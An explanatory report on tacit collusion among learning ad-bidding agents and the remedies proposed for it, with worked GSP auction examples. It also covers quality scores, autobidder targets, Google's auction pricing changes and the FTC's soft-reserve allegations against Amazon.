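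Alibaba's framework is designed to keep this gain without the loss of revenue. It divides the total reward among the agents, with an adjustable setting for how cooperative they are. It also gives each autobidder a "bar agent" that sets a personal minimum bid. The bar agent learns to raise the minimum to increase revenue, while the autobidder learns to lower it to save money, and training continues until they reach a balance. Wen and colleagues used bar agents because the usual formulas for reserve prices assume that bidders don't cooperate.

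To handle millions of advertisers, the framework groups those with the same goal and trains one agent for each group. In tests on industrial data and on Alibaba's advertising platform, it produced more total value and more revenue than several other methods. *Multi-Agent Cooperative Bidding Games for Multi-Objective Optimization in e-Commercial Sponsored Search* (2021) took a simpler approach for Taobao, one of Alibaba's shopping sites, by requiring jointly trained agents to meet a constraint on platform revenue. In its online tests, results for individual advertisers and global profit also improved.

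These systems are evidence that a platform can correct low bids among agents it trained to cooperate. They don't show that the same method would stop tacit collusion between independently owned agents, which a platform can't retrain. They also create a conflict of interest, because the company that receives the payments sets the lowest bid an advertiser's own agent may make.

### Restricting how advertisers' agents learn

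*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposes changing the agents and leaving the market as it is. Its method, CURB, reduces an agent's reward when the agent responds differently to a rival that has broken with the collusive pattern. The reward becomes

$$r - \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \bigl|\pi(a \mid \text{deviation}) - \pi(a \mid \text{cooperation})\bigr|,$$

where $\pi$ gives the probability of each action $a$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An agent that always bids 0.4 after a rival's low bid and always bids 2 after a raise would pay the full penalty of $\lambda$. An agent that ignored the difference would pay nothing.

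In the two-seller pricing game, a $\lambda$ of 0.05 had almost no effect, but 0.2 cut the extra profit from 88 percent of the gap between competition and monopoly to less than 1 percent. The penalty alone only partly worked, because two agents could keep charging the monopoly price without threatening each other. CURB therefore also feeds each agent invented experiences in which it undercuts a rival and the rival doesn't retaliate. With three sellers, a larger $\lambda$ of 0.5 brought the extra profit close to zero, although the formal guarantee covers only two sellers.

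CURB would be less useful against the low GSP bids in the three-advertiser runs. Constant bids of 3, 1 and 0.2 are a static equilibrium with revenue of 5.4, and agents that always made them would incur no penalty. Requiring domination-avoiding agents, which Nisan and Zerah prove can't collude in the pricing game, has the same weakness under GSP. The penalty could also discourage legitimate responses, such as moving to a cheaper position after a rival raises the price of the current one.

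An advertiser has little reason to install software that gives up the profits of collusion, so a regulator or the platform would probably have to require it. Whoever required it would then need to check compliance by inspecting the software or auditing its bids.

### People among the algorithms

Some advertisers still set their own bids, which may make collusion harder without any new rule. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyses a market where $N$ sellers offer the same product at prices between 0 and 1, production costs nothing, and the cheapest seller gets every sale. The AI agents start in an equilibrium that may keep the price as high as 1. One seller then stops using its agent and sets prices by hand, which the theory models as the play of a regret-minimizing player.

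If that seller was earning no more than the median, the average price falls to at most the order of

$$\frac{1+\ln N}{N}.$$

This expression equals 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.056 for a hundred, though the proof allows for a constant factor. All the sellers together can earn at most 1 per round, so a seller in the lower half originally earned at most about $2/N$. Pricing by hand can't earn it much more, because the original arrangement was an equilibrium. But a regret-minimizing seller always captures a reasonable share of the market's profit by undercutting, so it can earn this little only if prices are low.

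With $M$ such sellers, the long-run price is at most about $M/e^{M-1}$, whatever the other sellers do. This bound is 0.74 for two such sellers and 0.09 for five. Collina and colleagues also describe laboratory experiments by other researchers, in which prices rose as more sellers adopted AI agents.

The price can still stay close to 1 if the seller with the highest profit is the one that switches, or if the AI agents detect the change and settle on a new equilibrium. In the second case, the price can stay there because the agents no longer have to carry out the threats that supported the old equilibrium. More capable agents are more likely to adapt this way.

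This pricing game resembles a first-price auction for a single item, so the formulas don't apply directly to GSP. A regret-minimizing bidder would still disrupt bids of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, but could stay indefinitely at the static equilibrium with revenue of 5.4. A tester could replace one agent at a time with a regret-minimizing one, starting with the less profitable advertisers, then repeat the test while the other agents keep learning.

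### Competitive bids and the highest revenue

A search engine gains from higher bids even after they pass the competitive level. In the three-advertiser example, it earns 10 under competitive bidding, and the advertisers make a combined profit of 9. With a reserve of 1.8, it earns at least 12.6 and they make at most 6.4. With a reserve of 2.8, it earns 14 from the high-value advertiser, which makes a profit of 1. The second position stays empty, wasting clicks worth 4 to the middle-value advertiser. A search engine interested only in revenue would still prefer 2.8 to any lower reserve in the table. A regulator trying to undo collusion would have no reason to set the reserve above 1.

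Changing what advertisers can see raises the same conflict. Hiding rivals' bids raised revenue in the GSP simulations, but at the advertisers' expense. Revealing the lowest winning bid has had inconsistent effects, and only in first-price auctions. In Zhao and Berman's marketplace, letting sellers see each other's past bids increased collusion only slightly.

Shoppers may also lose from higher bids. Low ad bids could lead to lower product prices in that marketplace, so a remedy that only restored competitive bids would raise sellers' costs and probably their prices.

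## How far the simulations match real ad auctions

In most of the simulations, the same few advertisers compete in every round with fixed values, and each agent learns its result before bidding again. The auctioneer always applies the same rule. Real ad auctions differ on all these points, and some of the differences change what counts as a competitive bid.

### Quality scores and the competitive benchmark

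The big ad platforms don't rank ads by bid alone. Google and Microsoft tell advertisers that they combine the bid with a prediction of how users will respond to the ad, and charge about the minimum needed to keep the ad's position. Meta adds its own estimates of user response and ad quality to the bid, and has described its auction as a form of VCG. Amazon calls its pricing a form of GSP with reserve prices, and says its ranking formula has given more and more weight to relevance.

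In the simplest version, each ad has a quality score $q$, which multiplies the number of clicks it gets in any position. The auction ranks ads by $q \times b$, and the advertiser in position $i$ pays

$$p_i = \frac{q_{i+1}\,b_{i+1}}{q_i}$$

per click. The recursion for the competitive benchmark still works if every bid and value is first multiplied by its quality score.

Suppose the high-value advertiser in the three-advertiser example has a quality score of 0.5 and the other two have scores of 1. The weighted values are then 1.5, 2 and 1, so the middle-value advertiser should get the top position. The high-value advertiser's weighted bid is $1.5 - \tfrac{2}{5}(1.5-1) = 1.3$, which means an actual bid of 2.6. This advertiser can submit the highest bid and still come second. Competitive revenue is $5 \times 1.3 + 2 \times 1 = 8.5$, so a tester who kept the old benchmark of 10 would find a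 15 percent shortfall caused by the quality score, not by how the agents bid.

By Amazon's count, about 92 percent of the Sponsored Products ads (ads for single items that appear among search results) it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid. An outsider who doesn't know the scores can't calculate the benchmark.

Changing scores might also help agents learn. A losing advertiser will sometimes win when its score is high, and so find out that its bid matters. Few simulations include anything similar, but in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman add random variation to each bid before comparing them, to represent relevance scores and the advertisers' uncertainty.

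### Values, rivals and feedback

An advertiser's value per click depends on the conversion rate, the share of clicks that lead to a sale. If a sale brings a profit of 20 dollars and one click in 20 leads to a sale, a click is worth 1 dollar. Amazon reports that the conversion rate rose by more than 24 percent for individual Sponsored Products advertisers from 2021 to 2025, which would raise the value of that click to about 1.24 dollars. Bids that stayed constant would then fall relative to value, even if no advertiser changed strategy.

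Real auctions also have far more rivals than the simulations. Hundreds of thousands of ads may be eligible for a single Amazon search, and Amazon's systems cut these to fewer than a thousand candidates before ranking them. An agent could not keep a table of all its rivals' last bids, even if Amazon disclosed them. But the number of candidates overstates the competition for a position, since most of them may score far below the winner.

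A figure from Amazon suggests that a single rival can strongly affect bids. When one advertiser stopped bidding on certain keywords, its competitors' average bids on them fell by about 83 percent, from $15.96 to $2.74. The competitive benchmark also falls when a rival leaves, but usually by less. If the low-value advertiser leaves the three-advertiser example, the middle-value advertiser's benchmark bid drops by 25 percent, from 1.6 to 1.2. The much larger drop in Amazon's case suggests that advertisers watch how much they need to bid to win, though Amazon chose the case to support its argument and may have picked an extreme one.

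Amazon also says that 80 percent of bid changes on clicked Sponsored Products search ads came within a day of an earlier change. This figure counts changes, not advertisers, so a minority of very active automated campaigns could account for most of those rapid changes.

Agents on these platforms learn from much coarser data than a Q-learner gets. The most detailed feed Amazon describes delivers results hourly for each keyword and placement. An hour can contain many auctions against different rivals, so the agent may see only that its costs rose, and can't tell who raised them or whether a rival was responding to its bid. That should make tacit collusion sustained by punishment harder than in the full-information runs, but it doesn't prevent the low bids that result when losing agents stop learning.

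### Autobidders with budgets or return targets

Many advertisers give an autobidder a daily budget, or a target for the return on their spending, and let it choose bids to win as much value as it can. A budget lowers bids, as it does for pacing agents. A return target can raise bids above the advertiser's value even in a truthful auction, as with the value-maximizing bidders that Guan and colleagues studied.

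An autobidder might bid in two Vickrey auctions for one click each. The first click is worth $10 to the advertiser, and the highest rival bid is $4. The second is worth $5, and the highest rival bid is $9. The autobidder must win at least $1 of value for every $1 it spends across the two auctions combined.

| Bids | Clicks won | Value won | Payment | Return | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful: 10 and 5 | First | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 6 |
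| Doubled: 20 and 10 | Both | 15 | 13 | 1.15 | 2 |

The autobidder prefers to double its bids because doing so wins more value and still meets the target. It pays 9 for a click worth 5, which a profit-seeking bidder would never do, and covers the loss with the 6 it saved on the first click.

The advertiser may also want to misstate its target. An advertiser that cares about profit does better by asking for a return of 2, because the autobidder then cannot buy the second click and the profit stays at 6.

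With a test designed for profit-seeking agents, a tester could therefore mistake bids above value for a failure to learn, or mistake a drop in bids for collusion when advertisers have only tightened their targets. The VCG control is also much less useful, because truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy for autobidders with these targets. A tester would need to know each autobidder's goal before calculating a benchmark or its regret.

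Sometimes even the advertiser doesn't know what it bid. According to PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon*, Amazon's automatic strategies can raise a bid by up to 900 percent for certain placements.

### Google's changes to its own auction

On August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in the US government's case that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. According to the excerpts in the Justice Department's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, Mehta found that Google had profitably raised prices for search text ads "substantially above the competitive level". He also found that the product had become worse for advertisers, who received less information in search query reports and could no longer opt out of keyword matching. Decarolis and colleagues simulated these data restrictions, among others, and found that they raised the platform's revenue.

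Google raised prices in steps small enough for advertisers to overlook. The Current's *3 details advertisers need to know about the Google search ruling* quotes Mehta as observing that many advertisers "do not even realize that Google is responsible" for the price changes. In his September 2025 remedies opinion, Mehta again discussed what Google staff called pricing knobs. Search Engine Journal's *Google quietly raised ad prices court orders more transparency* reports that these raised prices by 5 to 15 percent at a time. PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* reports that Google wanted advertisers to mistake the increases for ordinary auction "noise".

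One of the knobs in the 2024 ruling was a randomized form of GSP, which sometimes swapped the top two ads when their scores were close. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the auction in the three-advertiser example swapped them half the time whenever the second bid was at least 80 percent of the first. At bids of 1.8, 1.6 and 1, the high-value advertiser would earn 7 in the top position and 4 in the second, or 5.5 on average. If it bid 2.2 instead, it would stop the swaps and earn 7 every time. Under ordinary GSP, its exact bid wouldn't matter as long as it stayed on top.

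Randomization therefore gives the top advertiser a reason to bid higher, much as the staircase auction does for a losing advertiser. But Aggarwal and colleagues wanted agents to learn truthful bids, while a seller can use swaps to raise bids even when they aren't too low.

Price changes of 5 to 15 percent are large enough to spoil a field study. The mergers between agency networks lowered Google's revenue by an estimated 11.3 percent, and a pricing change made around the same time could hide or mimic an effect of that size. Decarolis and Rovigatti compared many markets, which protects against changes that affect all of them equally, but not against changes aimed at particular keywords.

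Judge Mehta ordered Google to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions. He didn't require Google to give advertisers more detailed query data or bring back bidding on exact keywords, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that these measures would promote competition.

### The Amazon case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states sued Amazon on August 31, 2026. They allege that for years Amazon told advertisers it ran a second-price auction, where the winner pays one cent more than the next-highest bid, while secretly adding a surcharge that staff called a soft reserve price. They estimate that Amazon gained tens of billions of dollars.

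An ordinary, or hard, reserve keeps out any bid below it. A soft reserve keeps nobody out. As PPC Land describes the complaint, Amazon first ran a GSP auction and calculated the price it would produce, then raised that price towards the soft reserve, with the winner's own bid as the limit. In symbols, with bid $b$ and soft reserve $r$, the accounts imply a price of

$$\max\bigl(p^{\text{GSP}},\ \min(b, r)\bigr).$$

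If $r$ is above most bids, most winners pay what they bid, and the auction is close to first-price. The plaintiffs say this is what happened to Sponsored Products:

| Period | Share of clicks where the winner paid its own bid |
|---|---|
| September to October 2020 | 4% |
| 2021 | 30–40% |
| 2022 | 70% |
| October to November 2023 | 52–64% |
| 2024 | about 80% |

The 2020 and 2023 figures come from five-week stretches of internal weekly reports, so the table isn't one continuous series. Knowing that an advertiser paid its own bid also doesn't show how much it overpaid. A winner that bids 2.00 against a rival's 1.99 overpays by 0.01, while one that bids 5.00 against the same rival pays about two and a half times the competitive price.

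The complaint contains a close parallel to the second case. In February 2024, an advertiser's chief executive asked the head of Amazon Ads whether a $5 bid on a keyword would cost the full $5 if rivals bid $1.50 to $2. The answer explained GSP pricing, with an example in which a $2 bid against a $1 bid costs $1.01. The advertiser wrote back that it had bid $5 on every keyword as a result.

A hidden soft reserve would mislead anyone who assumes GSP prices when auditing agents. At the typical full-information bids of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6 in the three-advertiser example, GSP revenue is 7.2 and no agent has any regret. With a soft reserve of 2 on both positions, the same bids bring in 11.4. The high-value agent earns 6 but could have earned 8 by bidding 1.4, so its true regret is 2 per round. An audit based on GSP prices would miss this overpayment and understate the seller's revenue by more than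 a third.

#### Amazon's reply and the state of the case

Amazon doesn't deny using reserves. It says it introduced soft reserves because better relevance models let ads win with lower bids, which left valuable placements underpriced. It also says that no advertiser pays more than its bid, and that the training materials the FTC cites are old or simplified examples that few people saw. Amazon argues that advertisers, and the automated tools many of them use, respond to what they pay and what they sell, not to descriptions of the auction.

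Amazon's main evidence that advertisers weren't harmed is that the average cost per click for Sponsored Products search ads stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, after inflation, while more clicks led to sales. It also estimates that advertisers saved more than $8 billion from 2021 to 2025, compared with an auction that ranked ads by bid alone. As PPC Land points out, the FTC instead compares the price charged with the GSP price that Amazon's system had already calculated. Better ad matching can be worth a lot to advertisers without resolving the FTC's complaint about the price.

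Amazon's figures offer some support for the FTC's account. The company says average winning bids fell by 50 percent while average cost stayed flat. If the two averages cover the same ads, the price as a share of the winning bid must have roughly doubled, as it would under a growing surcharge. Amazon attributes the fall in bids to relevance ranking, but advertisers who had noticed the higher prices would also have bid less.

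The plaintiffs filed an updated complaint with fewer redactions in the autumn, as Newsroom America's *FTC and 22 States Reveal Unredacted Details in Amazon Ads Auction-Rigging Case* (2026) reported on November 5. In it, they allege that Amazon raised prices by as much as 250 percent to bring in an extra $87 million worldwide, according to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*. The FTC wants a permanent injunction, and the states also want refunds and civil penalties. The claims against Amazon remain allegations as of early December 2026.

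### When repeated bidding reveals a hidden charge

Whether advertisers learn from results, as Amazon argues, is partly a question about learning agents. Gans (2026), in *Soft Reserves, Learning and Bid Adjustment in Advertising Auctions*, examines when an advertiser that bids many times can detect a soft reserve, and finds that this depends mostly on what the platform reports. (Gans has consulted for Amazon on unrelated matters.)

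Suppose an advertiser always bids 10 and sees only how often it wins and what it pays on average. If the average is 8, its rivals may be bidding about 8, or they may be bidding about 6 and the advertiser is paying a surcharge. It cannot tell which, however many auctions it enters at the same bid. An advertiser that believes the second-price description has no reason to try another bid, because bidding its value is optimal in a second-price auction. Its reports remain consistent with that belief, so it never learns whether there is a surcharge.

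Suppose the report also flags each win where the charge equalled the bid. The flag wouldn't reveal any rival's bid. In Gans's model, rivals' bids vary continuously, so ties practically never happen, and the first flag is enough to refute the description of the auction as second-price. On a real platform with bids in whole cents, ties do occur, so an advertiser would need to see more than one flag.

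An advertiser with some doubt about the description is a harder case. It lowers its bid only a little, in proportion to its doubt, and a small cut produces little information. Without flags, the number of auctions it needs before a soft reserve seems the more likely explanation grows at least as fast as one over its initial doubt, so this lower bound is ten times larger for a 1 percent suspicion than for a 10 percent suspicion. With flags, its total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however long the campaign runs, but without them the loss can grow without limit if rivals sometimes bid more than the advertiser's value, even though the advertiser eventually learns the truth.

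This applies to advertisers that choose each bid to maximize current profit. A Q-learner doesn't rely on any description and tries bids at random, so it would discover that lower bids are more profitable without working out the pricing rule. Amazon's argument is therefore more convincing for automated tools that experiment widely than for an advertiser that enters its value and never changes it. However, Gans finds that every strategy involves a trade-off between losing money on test bids and learning slowly.

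Gans also suggests looking at the cost of extra wins. Suppose a bid of 8 wins 50 of 100 auctions and a bid of 10 wins 60. In a second-price auction, the ten extra wins cost at most 10 each. If winners pay their own bids, total cost rises from 400 to 600, so each extra win costs 20, twice the bid.

In a GSP auction with several positions, extra clicks can cost more than the bid even when the auctioneer is honest. An auditor using this method would therefore have to compare costs within the same position, or work out how much GSP itself would have added to the cost.

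Amazon's experience in December 2021 fits the model fairly well, if the complaint is accurate. On December 10, the auction team effectively removed a limit on the surcharge for each click, and prices rose sharply over the next five days. More than 20 agencies and advertisers noticed the jump without seeing any rival's bid and complained from December 13 onward. Some suspected that auctions for brand-name keywords had become close to first-price. Smaller increases during busy shopping periods were harder to spot because demand was also rising.

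When all advertisers know the real payment rule and have values drawn from the same distribution, they lower their bids until the soft reserve earns the seller no more than a second-price auction would. If only some adjust, the ad may go to an advertiser who values the click less. For example, someone who values a click at 12 and has learned to bid 9 will lose to someone who values it at 10 and still bids 10. A simulation could include this simply by mixing agents that know the real payment rule with agents that assume GSP.

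### What real bidders do

Field data rarely include advertisers' values, so researchers have to infer them from bids. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, did this for Microsoft's search auctions without assuming that bids were in equilibrium. They assumed only that an advertiser's regret was small. If some other fixed bid would have brought $\Delta C$ extra clicks for an extra payment of $\Delta P$, then an advertiser with value $v$ and regret of at most $\varepsilon$ must satisfy

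$$v\,\Delta C \le \Delta P + \varepsilon.$$

Each alternative bid gives one such condition, and together they leave a range of possible values for each level of regret.

At the bids of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6, for example, the middle-value advertiser could have bought 3 more clicks for 7.8, so with zero regret its value per click is at most 2.6. It could also have given up its 2 clicks and saved 1.2, so its value per click is at least 0.6. That range is wide because the bids never change. In real data, rivals and quality scores vary, and each change can narrow the range.

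They found that advertisers typically bid well below the values inferred this way. Competitive bids in GSP are also below value, so this isn't evidence of collusion. But the method can't rule collusion out either. At the collusive bids of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, zero regret would imply a value between 0.2 and about 0.87 for an advertiser whose real value is 2. An analyst who assumes low regret would conclude that the advertiser was competing normally and didn't value clicks much.

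Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter assigns the values. In *An Experimental Study of Sponsored-Search Auctions*, Che, Choi and Kim (2017) had people bid in a one-shot GSP auction and a dynamic version closer to practice. Participants' bids were broadly consistent with equilibrium but clearly higher than the competitive benchmark. Che and colleagues attribute much of the overbidding in the one-shot version to uncertainty about what rivals would do.

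So revenue was above the benchmark with human bidders but below it with most of the well-trained Q-learners. An advertiser who can't see rivals' bids faces the same kind of uncertainty as these subjects, which suggests that the full-information simulations predict human bidding poorly. But laboratory subjects play for an hour or two at most, while advertisers and their software can adjust their bids for years.

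### Effects on shoppers

Whether low ad bids hurt anyone besides the platform depends partly on product prices. Pay-per-click advertising acts like a production cost for the seller. If a click costs $1 and one click in ten leads to a sale, the seller spends $10 on ads for each sale they bring in. At 60 cents per click, that falls to $6, and a seller facing competition would probably pass some of the savings on to buyers.

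Zhao and Berman's simulated sellers did this when many shoppers looked only at sponsored products. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* also uses Amazon data on more than 2,000 search keywords and about 2 million products. Zhao and Berman estimated how hard it was for shoppers to keep searching from changes in product rankings and sales, and how common pricing algorithms were from the way sellers' prices moved together. Where searching was hard, greater use of algorithms was associated with lower prices, as the simulations had predicted.

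The data support the explanation only indirectly. Prices that move together might reflect shared costs instead of algorithms, and the index of algorithm use doesn't measure how sellers bid for ads. The pattern could have another cause, for example if large sellers with lower costs are more likely to use algorithms.

If the FTC is right in its lawsuit about Sponsored Products, their simplified first-price auction was closer to Amazon's actual pricing in 2024 than the GSP rule would have been. But their agents learn from each auction's real costs, while Amazon allegedly kept its advertisers from seeing those costs clearly.

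The same reasoning about costs suggests that a hidden surcharge would make products more expensive. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson says advertisers largely passed the higher costs on to consumers. Amazon replies that the complaint has no evidence that consumer prices rose, and that the plaintiffs' own damages model assumes advertisers passed nothing on. A price increase is plausible, but neither side has published an estimate of its size, which would depend on how much sellers spend on ads per sale and how strongly they compete.
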